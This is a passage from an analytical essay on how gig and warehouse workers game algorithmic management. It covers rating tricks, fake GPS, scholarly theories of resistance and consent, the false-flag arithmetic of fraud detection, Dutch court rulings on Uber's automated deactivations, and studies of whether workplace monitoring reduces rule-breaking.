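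Many labour scholars dispute this starting point because they think employers and workers have conflicting interests over pay and the pace of work. A designer sees a courier's refusal of a $3 order as a delay to eliminate by adjusting pay. But the organisers of #DeclineNow were using refusals to demand $7 an order, and a system that made refusing pointless would have taken away their means of doing so.

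Workers may also want different changes from the ones a designer would make. Drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) tried to keep their acceptance rates high in the hope of getting better trips, and one had set the app to accept every ride automatically. They wanted the platforms to explain how these rates affected the trips they were offered, and to stop counting it against them when they ended a ride because they felt unsafe.

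## The view that gaming is resistance, and the doubt about it

Scholars who think workers and employers have conflicting interests often treat gaming as a way for workers to push back. Much of their vocabulary comes from James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist who studied Malaysian peasants as combine harvesters arrived in their fields. The peasants worked slowly on purpose, pilfered, feigned ignorance and pretended to comply, but rarely confronted the people they worked for. Scott called these tactics everyday resistance. They took little planning and were safer than open revolt.

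Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, apply the idea to couriers. The couriers they interviewed wanted to earn a decent living, not to rip off the platforms, and most believed they could not have survived on the job by always following the rules. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, use the term "algoactivism" for workers' resistance to algorithmic control. Wurm, Matthiesen and colleagues (2025), in *From Connective to Collective Action*, define it to cover both individual and collective efforts. The term therefore covers both a secret trick and an international strike, which leaves open whether one leads to the other.

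### Why a trick might be legitimate

The case for tolerating tricks starts with the fact that self-employed couriers usually have no union to negotiate their fees and often can't find out why their prospects have changed. The delivery company Glovo refused to tell a Spanish courier why a customer had rated him badly, even though the rating had lowered the score that decided how early he could book shifts. Appeals can be just as frustrating. An American ride-hailing driver who had criticised a passenger for being late lost his account over "inappropriate conversations" that he says never took place.

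An employee with a grievance can at least take it to a manager. Platform workers who can't bargain, see the rules or get a mistake corrected can argue that they are entitled to use whatever influence the app leaves them.

This argument supports some tricks better than others. A driver who can't contest an unfair rating has a good reason to avoid passengers who seem likely to give one. The argument doesn't justify overcharging a passenger, who didn't write the rules. It also weakens as conditions improve, because a worker who can get a fair hearing has less need for tricks.

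### The standards couriers apply to each other

Bonini and Treré interviewed couriers in China, India, Italy, Mexico and Spain, and found that they have moral standards of their own. The two researchers explain these standards using the historian E. P. Thompson's idea of a "moral economy". Thompson argued that the crowds in England's eighteenth-century food riots were driven by hunger and also by a belief that bread had a fair price, at which they tried to make merchants sell. Bonini and Treré think an Uber driver who manipulates a low fare may have a similar motive.

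| Practice | Platforms' position | Couriers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Using a bot to book shifts | Do not prohibit it | Unfair competition |
| Running several accounts on one platform | Ban couriers they catch | Unfair competition, according to most |
| Swapping shifts through a private chat | Provide no way to swap | Help for a colleague |
| Keeping a customer's food | Do not allow it | Frowned on in Western countries; acceptable in India if the courier is poor and hungry |

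Bots that grab shifts as soon as they appear cost up to €30–50 a month. Couriers dislike them, even though the platforms don't prohibit them. But couriers happily transfer shifts to each other when the app has no way to do it. One announces in a chat exactly when they will give up the shift, and the other waits, ready to take it. In Mexico and China, some couriers who have reached their daily target log off so that others can get more orders.

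Couriers seem to care most about whether a colleague loses work. Similarly, the platform managers whom Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed tended to use the word "gaming" for tricks that hurt other couriers. Many couriers might therefore support their platform if it acts against bots or duplicate accounts.

Couriers may not meet these standards. One courier in Spain said that almost all of them had stolen an order at least once. The standards also seem to protect colleagues much better than customers.

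### Before, during and after a job

Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, compared two large platforms under the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. RideHail assigns passengers to drivers, while customers on FindWork choose freelancers for jobs such as software development and design. Cameron drove for RideHail on and off for three years and took notes on 112 rides as a passenger. Rahman used FindWork as a freelancer and as a customer. Together they conducted more than 180 interviews. FindWork also gave Rahman the messages from 200 projects, which are especially useful because they show freelancers using tricks rather than describing them afterwards.

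Workers had the most freedom before a job began, because the customer could not rate them yet. Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm a name or a pick-up point, and cancelled if the passenger seemed rude. They also pressed passengers to cancel unwanted trips, because the software didn't count a passenger's cancellation against the driver. At airports, a passenger's cancellation also let the driver stay at the front of the queue. Some freelancers asked customers to promise five stars before they would start, and one offered a lower price in return.

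During a job, freelancers persuaded satisfied customers to split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. Suppose a freelancer has one five-star project and one three-star project, for an average of 4. If the satisfied customer splits the five-star project into four contracts and gives each five stars, the average rises to 4.6 although the work is the same.

Another freelancer failed to finish an Android app and feared a bad rating. He refunded part of the fee and withheld the code until the customer gave him five stars. Drivers sometimes cancelled a trip just before reaching the destination so that an unhappy passenger couldn't rate it. They lost part of the fare and the platform's insurance for the rest of the ride.

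Drivers could do little after a job. Those who expected a low rating gave the passenger a low rating too, hoping that RideHail would discount both ratings. They had no way of knowing whether this worked. Others disputed ratings or complaints, although they rarely expected to win. One driver got his money back after he offered RideHail a video showing that he had picked up the right passenger.

Cameron and Rahman had no data from either platform about its algorithms, so they can't say how much these tricks helped. Some may not have been worth the trouble. RideHail averages a driver's ratings over the last 500 rides, so getting one star instead of five lowers an experienced driver's average by only 0.008, compared with 0.2 for a driver with 20 rated rides. Giving up part of a fare to avoid one bad rating makes much more sense for a new driver, unless the passenger might also make a complaint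 serious enough to close the account.

Cameron and Rahman argue that workers who use these tricks both adapt to the platforms' control and weaken it. When a driver turns down a passenger, the platform has to find another driver, and when a freelancer cancels a project, the platform loses its commission. But much of the harm falls on customers. The next person to hire the freelancer with the split contracts relies on a misleading average rating, and the customer who wanted the Android app had to trade an honest rating for the code. A driver who gives up pay to protect a rating has also accepted that the rating matters more.

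### How beating a quota can serve the employer

Sociologists studied this kind of acceptance in factories long before apps existed. Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a Chicago machine shop in the 1940s and described its piecework in a 1952 article. The men limited their earnings to about $1.25 an hour on jobs that paid well, because they expected managers to cut the rate if they earned more. They slowed down on jobs that paid badly and settled for the guaranteed hourly wage. In both cases, the employer got less work than the men could have done.

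Michael Burawoy took a job in the same factory about thirty years later and asked why people there worked as hard as they did. The machinists played a game they called "making out", trying to beat the quota by enough to earn a bonus. They improvised tools, sped up their machines and stayed on good terms with the man who scheduled their jobs. Burawoy saw the game as a form of exploitation but became absorbed in it anyway. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he described finding himself "spontaneously cooperating with management". Nobody was forcing him to work hard, and he didn't think the bonus explained it. Winning relieved the boredom and gave the men a sense of pride.

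Burawoy concluded that playing the game produces consent to its rules. A machinist trying to beat the quota isn't asking who set it or who keeps the profit. Researchers now call this kind of contest a "work game". Workers invent it for themselves, but it may also raise output.

The two studies are consistent, because Burawoy's colleagues also held back. They avoided reporting more than 140% of the standard rate, for the same reason as Roy's colleagues. The game made them work harder up to a point and then limited their effort. Whether it helped the employer overall depends on how hard they would have worked without it, which neither sociologist could observe.

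Cameron's *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022) identifies two games among ride-hailing drivers. In the relational game, drivers offer friendly service and small gifts to win high ratings, and they track their progress in the app. In the efficiency game, they avoid doing anything extra, try to earn as much as possible for their time, and keep their own records of their earnings. Both games keep drivers engaged, but drivers in the efficiency game can use their records to judge whether the platform is worth working for.

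### Uber's games and the drivers' own

In 2018 Uber released a new driver app with points, status levels and bonus targets. For *Gamification and work games*, Vasudevan and Chan (2022) read 157 long discussions on the forum UberPeople.net to study how drivers responded. They describe two ways of playing but don't try to measure how common each is.

Some drivers were "grinding", or repeating trips to earn Uber's rewards. One spent nearly a week on one target. Another described losing track of time until the work was over, much as gamblers do at a machine. One reward was seeing a trip's length and direction before accepting it, which drivers could do only if they kept their acceptance rate at 85% or higher.

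Other drivers engaged in what Vasudevan and Chan call "oppositional play", inventing games against Uber. Uber had begun to replace multiplied surge fares with a flat bonus, which Garg and Nazerzadeh's theory supported and which gave drivers less reason to refuse short trips. But drivers found they could enter a surge area, secure the bonus and then use it on an ordinary trip in a neighbouring town. They called this "Mario Karting", after a video game.

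In "longhauling", a driver took a route several miles longer but no slower. The passenger had already agreed to a fare, so the extra pay came from Uber. Some drivers posted screenshots of trips on which Uber lost money. "Shuffling" meant avoiding a passenger for five minutes to collect a $5 no-show fee from them. Drivers on the forum argued about shuffling, and its critics said it was unfair to honest drivers and could get everyone into trouble.

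Vasudevan and Chan conclude that even drivers who play against Uber ultimately consent to its rules, because Uber sets the conditions and can deactivate them. They suggest leaving may be the only way to opt out. But if staying on the app counts as consent, a driver who can't afford to leave consents by definition, and no trick could count as evidence against the theory. The peasants Scott studied also stayed in the fields, and they faked some of their compliance. Burawoy made a more specific claim, that the game itself gets people to do more for their employer. Grinding fits that description well, but a longhaul that loses Uber money does not.

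### Three degrees of consent at Amazon

Cheon and Erickson use Burawoy's theory to sort the tricks of Amazon warehouse workers into three categories. Most are "active consent-resistance", in which workers fool the tracking system but still try to get a good score. Some pickers, for example, scan reprinted barcodes from one spot. In "passive consent-resistance", workers break a rule unnoticed while keeping up their rate. Some sit on cases of bottled water because their workstations have no chairs and they can't take breaks there. In "non-consenting resistance", workers avoid working under the system by hiding in the toilets or clocking in with a false location.

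These categories usefully separate workers who accept the score as a goal from those who don't, and they show that a worker can resist and consent in the same act. But it can be hard to tell which category a trick belongs to. For example, a few minutes in the toilet count as active consent-resistance if the worker fits them between two scans, and as non-consenting resistance if the worker is hiding.

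The categories also don't rank tricks by how justified they are. Clocking in with a false location is classed among the most defiant tricks, yet it gets the worker paid for hours they did not work. The worker who sits on a case of water accepts far more of Amazon's system but has a much better excuse.

### More money or more power?

A trick can raise a worker's income without changing who decides what the work pays. One sign of a shift in power would be that workers who never use the trick also benefit. Another would be that workers can refuse something without being worse off for it.

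Splitting contracts fails this test. If every freelancer on FindWork did it, ratings would rise across the platform and customers would still hire the highest-rated freelancers. Longhauling also fails, at least on the forum's evidence, because the driver earns more on one trip while Uber still sets the rates.

The limit on output in Roy's machine shop is a better example of resistance. A man who held his output to $1.25 an hour gave up money that day, but he helped to protect the piece rate for everyone who did the same job. This only worked if the others held back too, so it depended on the workers having some influence over one another. #DeclineNow had a similar aim, since any rise in pay per order would also have benefited couriers outside the campaign.

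Indonesian drivers had partial success with their unofficial apps, which did more than fake locations. Bonini and Treré report that the platform Gojek copied some of the apps' ideas, which presumably also helped drivers who had never used an unofficial app. But Gojek got free product development and still decided which ideas to adopt. Drivers would have gained more power if they had also won a say in later changes.

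### From tricks to strikes

Gaming the algorithm might make collective bargaining less likely. A courier with a private way to get good orders has less to gain from a strike. The courier also has a reason to keep the method secret, while bargaining requires workers to say openly what they want.

Sharing tricks can also bring workers together. Couriers learn them in private chat groups, where they complain about employers they would never criticise in a company chat. In August 2020 the Indian delivery platform Swiggy cut couriers' pay in at least four cities. A few couriers set up a WhatsApp group and invited others, and within days more than 500 people were protesting outside a Swiggy office in Delhi. The group later founded the All-India Gig Workers' Union, which organised strikes in several cities that September.

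Couriers can also use what they learn about the software to organise. In Turin, a group brought together by a lawyer changes one thing at a time, such as the courier's distance from the restaurant, to test how delivery apps assign orders. The results could help a courier get better orders, and they could also help a union decide what to demand.

The largest body of evidence on how drivers organise comes from UberPeople.net, the forum where Vasudevan and Chan found Mario Karting. Wurm and colleagues analysed more than 380,000 posts from ten years of the forum and found that protests there moved from "connective action", in which people spread a cause through their own online networks, towards more organised "collective action". The protests also became more international and more aggressive, and attracted more media coverage.

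So drivers who swap tricks and drivers who plan strikes can share a forum for years without one activity displacing the other. But Wurm and colleagues studied how drivers organise protests, not whether those who shared tricks later joined the protests. Vasudevan and Chan cite a survey by the labour scholar Michael Maffie, which found that drivers who took part more in online communities were more interested in joining a labour association. The communities may have increased their interest, or drivers who already wanted an association may have been more likely to go online to look for colleagues.

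Amazon's warehouses are a counterexample. Cheon and Erickson found many tricks there, and online communities that shared them, but little collective action. They suggest that measuring each worker separately encourages individual games, and that Amazon's efforts to prevent unions may also be responsible. The evidence fits better with the idea that contact between workers, rather than gaming, prepares them to organise. In Delhi, a pay cut prompted couriers to organise, and to do so they needed a way to reach one another.

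### Who never learns the tricks

If gaming counters the employer's power, it does so more for some workers than for others. When Cameron asked drivers to introduce her to others she could interview, most couldn't, because they didn't know any other drivers. Such drivers can still read public forums, but some of the most useful contacts are in private groups. Bonini and Treré found that couriers set up small chats of five to ten people and invited only colleagues they had become friends with. In India, they also found a wide gap in knowledge of the software between couriers from big cities and those in provincial towns.

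A single bad rating hurts new workers most, and they have had the least time to learn how to avoid one. Platforms that let high-scoring couriers book shifts first add to this disadvantage. In a city with many experienced Glovo couriers, a newcomer could find it almost impossible to get enough shifts to raise their score, and a colleague's booking bot would take some of the few shifts left.

Other tricks depend on having steady work. Through its rewards programme, Uber showed drivers who accepted enough trips the length of new trips in advance, so they could turn down the worst ones. But drivers who worked part-time, or at quiet times and places, found it hard to move up the programme's tiers within each three-month period.

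A union contract or a published pay rule would cover these people whether or not they had friends in the right chat. This is probably the best reason not to accept gaming as a substitute for bargaining, even if each trick is justified.

### Why employers let some tricks pass

Cameron told Knowledge@Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, that platforms probably don't monitor conversations in which workers ask for good ratings, and are "sort of letting it go". This could reflect respect for workers' judgement, but it also has several less generous explanations.

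Checking every conversation costs money. Platforms also have a legal reason not to control workers too closely, because doing so can make contractors look like employees. FindWork later began reminding people to keep their conversations on the site, but did not penalise those who ignored the reminder. According to Bonini and Treré, delivery platforms let couriers work for competitors only because European unions could use a ban to argue that the couriers were not self-employed.

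Employers may also tolerate a trick because it makes them money. A Chinese courier who takes a shortcut instead of the app's route delivers more meals an hour, and a stower who scans ten books in a row shelves them faster. If Burawoy is right, a game like this also makes the job easier to bear, so people work harder and may stay longer.

How an employer treats tricks that lower output is therefore more revealing. One Amazon worker told Cheon that the company had immediately fired friends who were caught sitting in the break room while clocked in. An employer that cared only about output would fire them and leave alone the stower who scanned books in a batch. The contrast does not prove that Amazon cares only about output, though, because being paid to sit in a break room is also a more serious breach than scanning books in a batch.

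## Can a system tell gaming from honest work?

A delivery platform can't watch its couriers the way a manager can watch workers on site, so it has to look for gaming in much the same data that the couriers are gaming. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of a Dutch court case, Uber used fraud-detection software called ERAF that applied dozens of rules. Uber treated its anti-fraud methods as trade secrets, but the usual checks are easy to understand. Honest workers can fail every one of them.

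### What the checks look for

Some checks look for odd routes or odd choices. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber suspended some European drivers because its systems had flagged them as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Software can spot a detour by comparing the driver's route with the recommended one, but the driver may have met a closed road, or the passenger may have asked to stop at a cash machine. A driver who keeps accepting trips and cancelling them may be trying to get better ones or may have an unreliable car.

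Software can also look for impossible speeds. If a phone reports two positions 200 metres apart within two seconds, the courier would have had to travel at 360 km/h, so at least one position is wrong. Switching on a fake GPS app can cause such a jump, but so can tall buildings, which reflect satellite signals and can make an honest courier's phone report the wrong position.

Device checks are meant to detect the faking tool itself. Many fake GPS apps replace the location from the phone's own receiver with one from software, and Android phones can report this to an app. An external GPS receiver connected by Bluetooth can trigger the same warning, and a driver might buy one because the phone's own readings are poor. Platforms can also compare the GPS position with the apparent location of the internet connection, but a courier who uses a virtual private network for privacy may seem to be in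 another country.

A platform can look for people who run several accounts, or who return after a ban, by checking which accounts share a phone, a bank account or an address. Some honest workers would also look suspicious, such as two brothers who share a flat and a bank account, or a courier who bought a second-hand phone from someone the platform had banned. Bad light or an old photo can also make a genuine account holder fail the face checks that platforms use against account sharing.

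### Why most flagged workers may be innocent

Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 workers send false signals, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It flags 190 cheats and 294 honest workers, so about 61% of the people it flags are innocent. This happens even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one worker, because honest workers outnumber cheats 49 to 1.

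In general, if a share *p* of workers are gaming, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the innocent share of those flagged is

(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]

If 10% of workers were faking signals instead of 2%, the same detector would flag 950 guilty workers and 270 honest ones, so only 22% of those flagged would be innocent. A platform therefore needs some idea of how common gaming is to know how far to trust a flag. A detector that works well in a city where fake GPS apps are common could mostly flag honest workers in a city where they are rare.

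A second piece of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the platform also checks handover records, and this check flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest workers. The platform acts only if a worker fails both checks.

| Evidence | Guilty workers | Honest workers | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 190 | 294 | 61% |
| Both checks, with independent errors | 152 | 15 | 9% |
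| Both checks, with shared errors | 152 | 147 | 49% |

The second check lets another 38 cheats escape but spares about 279 honest workers. The last row assumes that half of the honest workers who fail the first check also fail the second, for example because both checks rely on the same faulty GPS signal. An odd route and an impossible speed calculated from one GPS track are not really two pieces of evidence. A restaurant's record of when the courier arrived, or a photo taken at the customer's door, is a much better second check.

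How often the detector runs also matters. If it wrongly flagged a random 3% of honest workers every week, 79% would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as couriers who have old phones or work among tower blocks. Platforms that move from warnings to a permanent ban treat repeated flags as stronger evidence, even though a recurring fault can also produce them.

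Each mistake can be expensive for the worker. The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025) describes a Massachusetts courier, Steve McDougall, who earned about $900 a week from Uber Eats and DoorDash. If each of the 294 honest workers in the example lost a week's work at that rate, they would lose about $265,000 in total.

### What is known about real mistakes

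Outsiders rarely see a platform's error rate, so most of the evidence comes from workers. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports the Texas survey of 127 platform workers that Simet and Bacciarelli cited. Forty of the workers had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them.

The "nearly half" therefore refers to fewer than 20 people, and Human Rights Watch says the sample can't represent other workers. The figure also covers deactivations for any reason, including lateness and low ratings, so it isn't an error rate for fraud detection. It could be too high if workers who felt wronged were more likely to respond, but it could also miss mistakes that platforms never corrected, since more than a third of the deactivated workers couldn't work out how to appeal.

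Two cases show how such mistakes happen. In November 2020 the Texan delivery company Favor deactivated Lucy M., alleging that she had not completed a delivery. She sent photos and location data showing that she had, and Favor reinstated her a week later. By then she was falling behind on her rent. The same month, the grocery-delivery company Shipt told Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Screenshots that Human Rights Watch reviewed showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the required online course anyway, because it seemed easier than appealing, and Shipt then deactivated her for not taking it. She had to repeat the course twice to get her account back, although Shipt already had the evidence that would have cleared her.

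Larger reinstatement figures can mislead in the other direction. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports a claim by the Independent Drivers Guild that about 4,000 drivers had regained their accounts, which Uber said it couldn't confirm. A guild spokesperson said drivers often lose their accounts over late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork and get them back once they fix the problem. Those closures may have been correct at the time. The guild said false accusations by passengers are harder to overturn, though dash-cam footage can disprove them.

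### Unequal errors in face checks

Face-checking software turns the selfie and the photo on file into numbers, calculates how similar they are, and passes the worker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also locks out more genuine account holders. DoorDash checks 100,000 or more couriers each week. If its software wrongly rejected one in a thousand of them, about 100 honest people would fail every week.

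The best-known evidence on unequal errors comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The algorithms were often 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Asian or African American than if they were white. This kind of error lets impostors in, though people often cite it as if it described honest workers losing their accounts. The error that locks out the real account holder varied less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three. In photos from border crossings, it was generally more common for people born in Africa or the Caribbean.

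Newer software is probably more accurate, but a courier's selfie on a dark street may be harder to match than a border photo. Even a threefold difference matters when people have to pass the check repeatedly to keep working.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after the company said his selfies did not match his profile. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Uber paid to settle it in 2024. No tribunal ruled on whether the software worked less well for Black couriers.

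### What the Dutch courts said about Uber's human reviewers

Uber's main answer to worries about false flags is that people check what the software finds. Drivers challenged this claim in court in Amsterdam. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an early ruling that ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers. But the ruling was a default judgment, so the court had not heard Uber's defence.

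A more important case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Three of them received messages that gave no details of the allegations. Uber told the court that ERAF only raised the suspicion, and that two members of its risk team then had to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud.

A lower court had accepted that people were involved in Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of them. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in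 which Uber's Kraków risk team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. It therefore treated the three decisions as fully automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had really been involved in that decision.

The court did not decide whether any of the four had cheated, so its ruling is evidence about Uber's reviews rather than ERAF's accuracy. The two are connected, though, because a reviewer who looks only at the data that triggered a flag will often repeat the software's mistake, as in the last row of the table. Talking to the driver can bring in information that the data lacks.

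According to TaxiPoint, Uber replied that the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers" deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The Dutch data protection authority has since found a wider problem, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says that no human took part when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud.

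Uber is appealing. It says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. It also told the Associated Press that it dropped the policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the practice has stopped. The case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers, but the authority has not published how many drivers the suspensions affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The published accounts of the decision also don't include how many of the suspended drivers were innocent.

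### Would an explanation help cheats?

Uber also refused to tell the drivers how its fraud detection worked, arguing that the information would help people get round the checks and help competitors. The appeal court said that the legal exception Uber relied on covers copies of personal data, not information about how an automated decision works, and that Uber had not shown why it needed to withhold everything.

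*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses this ruling and two linked ones about Uber and its competitor Ola. It explains that the companies had to name the factors behind a decision and give their relative weight in general terms, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. The court thought they could do this and still protect their trade secrets.

Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

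The worry about cheats is reasonable, but it applies to some information more than to other information. If Uber tells a driver that their route on 3 May was four kilometres longer than recommended, the driver can point to roadworks but still doesn't know how long a detour has to be to trigger a flag. If hundreds of drivers compared their explanations in a group chat, they might work out the limit. EU law already makes some allowance for this. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that online marketplaces must explain the main factors in their rankings but need not reveal details that would let people game them.

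The court also held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost his claim for information. Metikoš criticises this because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that the Austrian regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. Oddly, under the Dutch ruling, a platform that introduces genuine human review may owe drivers less explanation than one that doesn't.

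### Three questions behind one score

Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator's summary of the linked case. A single score like this can merge three separate questions: whether the signal differed from reality, whether the worker intended the mismatch, and whether the mismatch harmed anyone. The answers vary widely across familiar cases.

| Case | Was the signal false? | Was it deliberate? | Who was harmed? |
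|---|---|---|---|
| GPS jumps between tall buildings | Yes | No | Probably nobody |
| Courier taps "arrived" early at a slow restaurant | Yes | Yes | Few people, if the food arrives at the same time |
| Drivers log off together to raise the fare | No, they really are offline | Yes | Passengers |
| Driver hangs a phone in a tree near a depot | The phone's location is right, the driver's is wrong | Yes | Drivers who are really nearby |
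| Unlicensed driver uses someone else's account | Yes | Yes | Passengers, who have no insurance |

Data can often show what really happened if some of it comes from a separate source. The customer's phone, a handover code or a photo at the door can confirm where a courier was. Workers can sometimes check the platform's records too. Binns and colleagues found that British Uber drivers who requested their data typically received 40 to 45 files, including profiles and scores Uber had applied to them. But the files took so much cleaning and interpretation that few drivers could have used them to contest an accusation without help.

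Intent is harder to establish. If a driver's reported location jumps to the front of the airport queue every evening, and never to anywhere less profitable, a fault is unlikely, though an innocent explanation is still possible. Whether a driver has broken Uber's rule against accepting trips "without intending to complete them" depends entirely on the driver's state of mind. The obvious way to find out more is to ask the driver and check the answer, perhaps against a garage bill if the driver blames the car.

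Some of the harm from gaming is easier to measure than the rest. A platform that knows a location was false could rerun its matching software with the true location and see which driver would have got the trip. It could also measure how much longer the passenger waited. It would struggle to count the people who saw a high fare and took the bus. No data can settle whether two extra minutes of waiting is serious enough to justify closing an account.

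A good detector would probably give a high score for gaming to a driver who fakes a location only to make up for a bad map, because the signal is false and deliberate. Someone would have to ask the driver why, and then check the map, to learn that the passenger got the nearest car.

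## Do closer monitoring and secrecy reduce gaming?

An employer that struggles to tell gaming from honest work can monitor workers more closely to get better evidence, or hide its rules so workers don't know what to fake. People who favour enforcement expect both to reduce gaming, while people who would rather redesign the measure or bargain with workers expect the gaming to move elsewhere. Few studies measure gaming itself, but several measure how theft, rule-breaking and effort change when employers watch more closely.

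### Restaurant theft and hospital hand-washing

Monitoring worked well in American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed software called Restaurant Guard. Some waiters were pocketing customers' cash and then falsifying the record by cancelling the sale in the till. The software searched the till data for the most blatant cases and sent managers a weekly report. Installation dates depended on the vendor's travel schedule rather than on how much theft a restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with others still waiting for it.

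Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by far more, about $2,975 a week or 7%. The waiters may have been stealing much more than the software could detect, or they may have made up for the lost income by selling more, since they earned tips on sales. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests better service.

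Most of the improvement came from the same waiters behaving differently. Waiters who had stolen were more likely than others to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a theft report, so managers probably dismissed few of them. In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also consider whether waiters worked harder because the restaurant seemed fairer, or because they felt more closely supervised in general.

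Hospital staff often wash their hands less than half the time they should, and hospitals have used monitoring to change this. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied a system that tracked individual caregivers electronically. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Hand-washing increased a great deal and then declined. After three years, dispenser use had fallen to its level in the first month of monitoring, UCLA Anderson Review reports, although the researchers calculated that it would take ten years to fall to its level before the programme.

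Some hospital units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Average use there fell to 28.4 times a day, compared with 35. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that the tracking programme had weakened caregivers' own motivation. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers*, a smaller study of 19 doctors and 53 nurses, also found that hand-washing declined once a feedback programme ended. An employer that relies on monitoring may therefore have to keep paying for it and following up on the results.

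### When truckers could no longer fake their hours

American truckers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all truckers to use electronic logging devices, which are harder to manipulate.

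*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms with eight large ones before and after the mandate. The large firms had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

At firms with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, but unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have increased.

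The researchers call this offence displacement, a criminology term for when stricter control of one offence leads people to commit another. Many truckers earn more the further they drive. A driver who used to drive 12 hours at 60 miles an hour covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, the driver has to average more than 65 miles an hour.

Enforcement did reduce violations of the hours rules. In an earlier analysis, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the same researchers found intentional violations, such as false logs, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and to 6.0% once penalties increased in April 2018. They suspect that some drivers kept breaking the rules because inspections were rare.

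The evidence on dangerous driving is less certain. Inspectors found fewer false logs at small firms, which may have given them more time to record other offences. Crash records don't depend on inspectors' time, and owner-operators' weekly crashes rose by 11.6% between 2017 and 2018, but that is a raw count. After adjusting for freight volumes and the number of firms, the researchers concluded only that small firms' crash record had not improved relative to large firms'.

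In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, a response from a trucking association, Heller and Sanner dispute that the mandate's main goal was to reduce crashes. But the Department of Transportation had estimated in 2015 that such a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

The truckers and the waiters may have reacted similarly. Both lost income when monitoring stopped them from breaking a rule, and both had another way to earn it back. Waiters could sell more drinks, which suited the restaurant, and truckers could drive faster. To predict the effects of closer monitoring, an employer should therefore look at what else the pay system rewards.

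### Cheating and effort under surveillance

Some research suggests that monitoring can increase rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could mean that employers monitor people who already break rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more, though the article doesn't give the size of the difference.

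Thiel and colleagues think people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own behaviour. Monitored participants were more likely to hold the person in charge responsible for their own actions. They cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had been promised. These findings are compatible with the restaurant study, because a waiter could expect the software to expose the theft itself, whereas people under general surveillance may think they can cheat without consequences.

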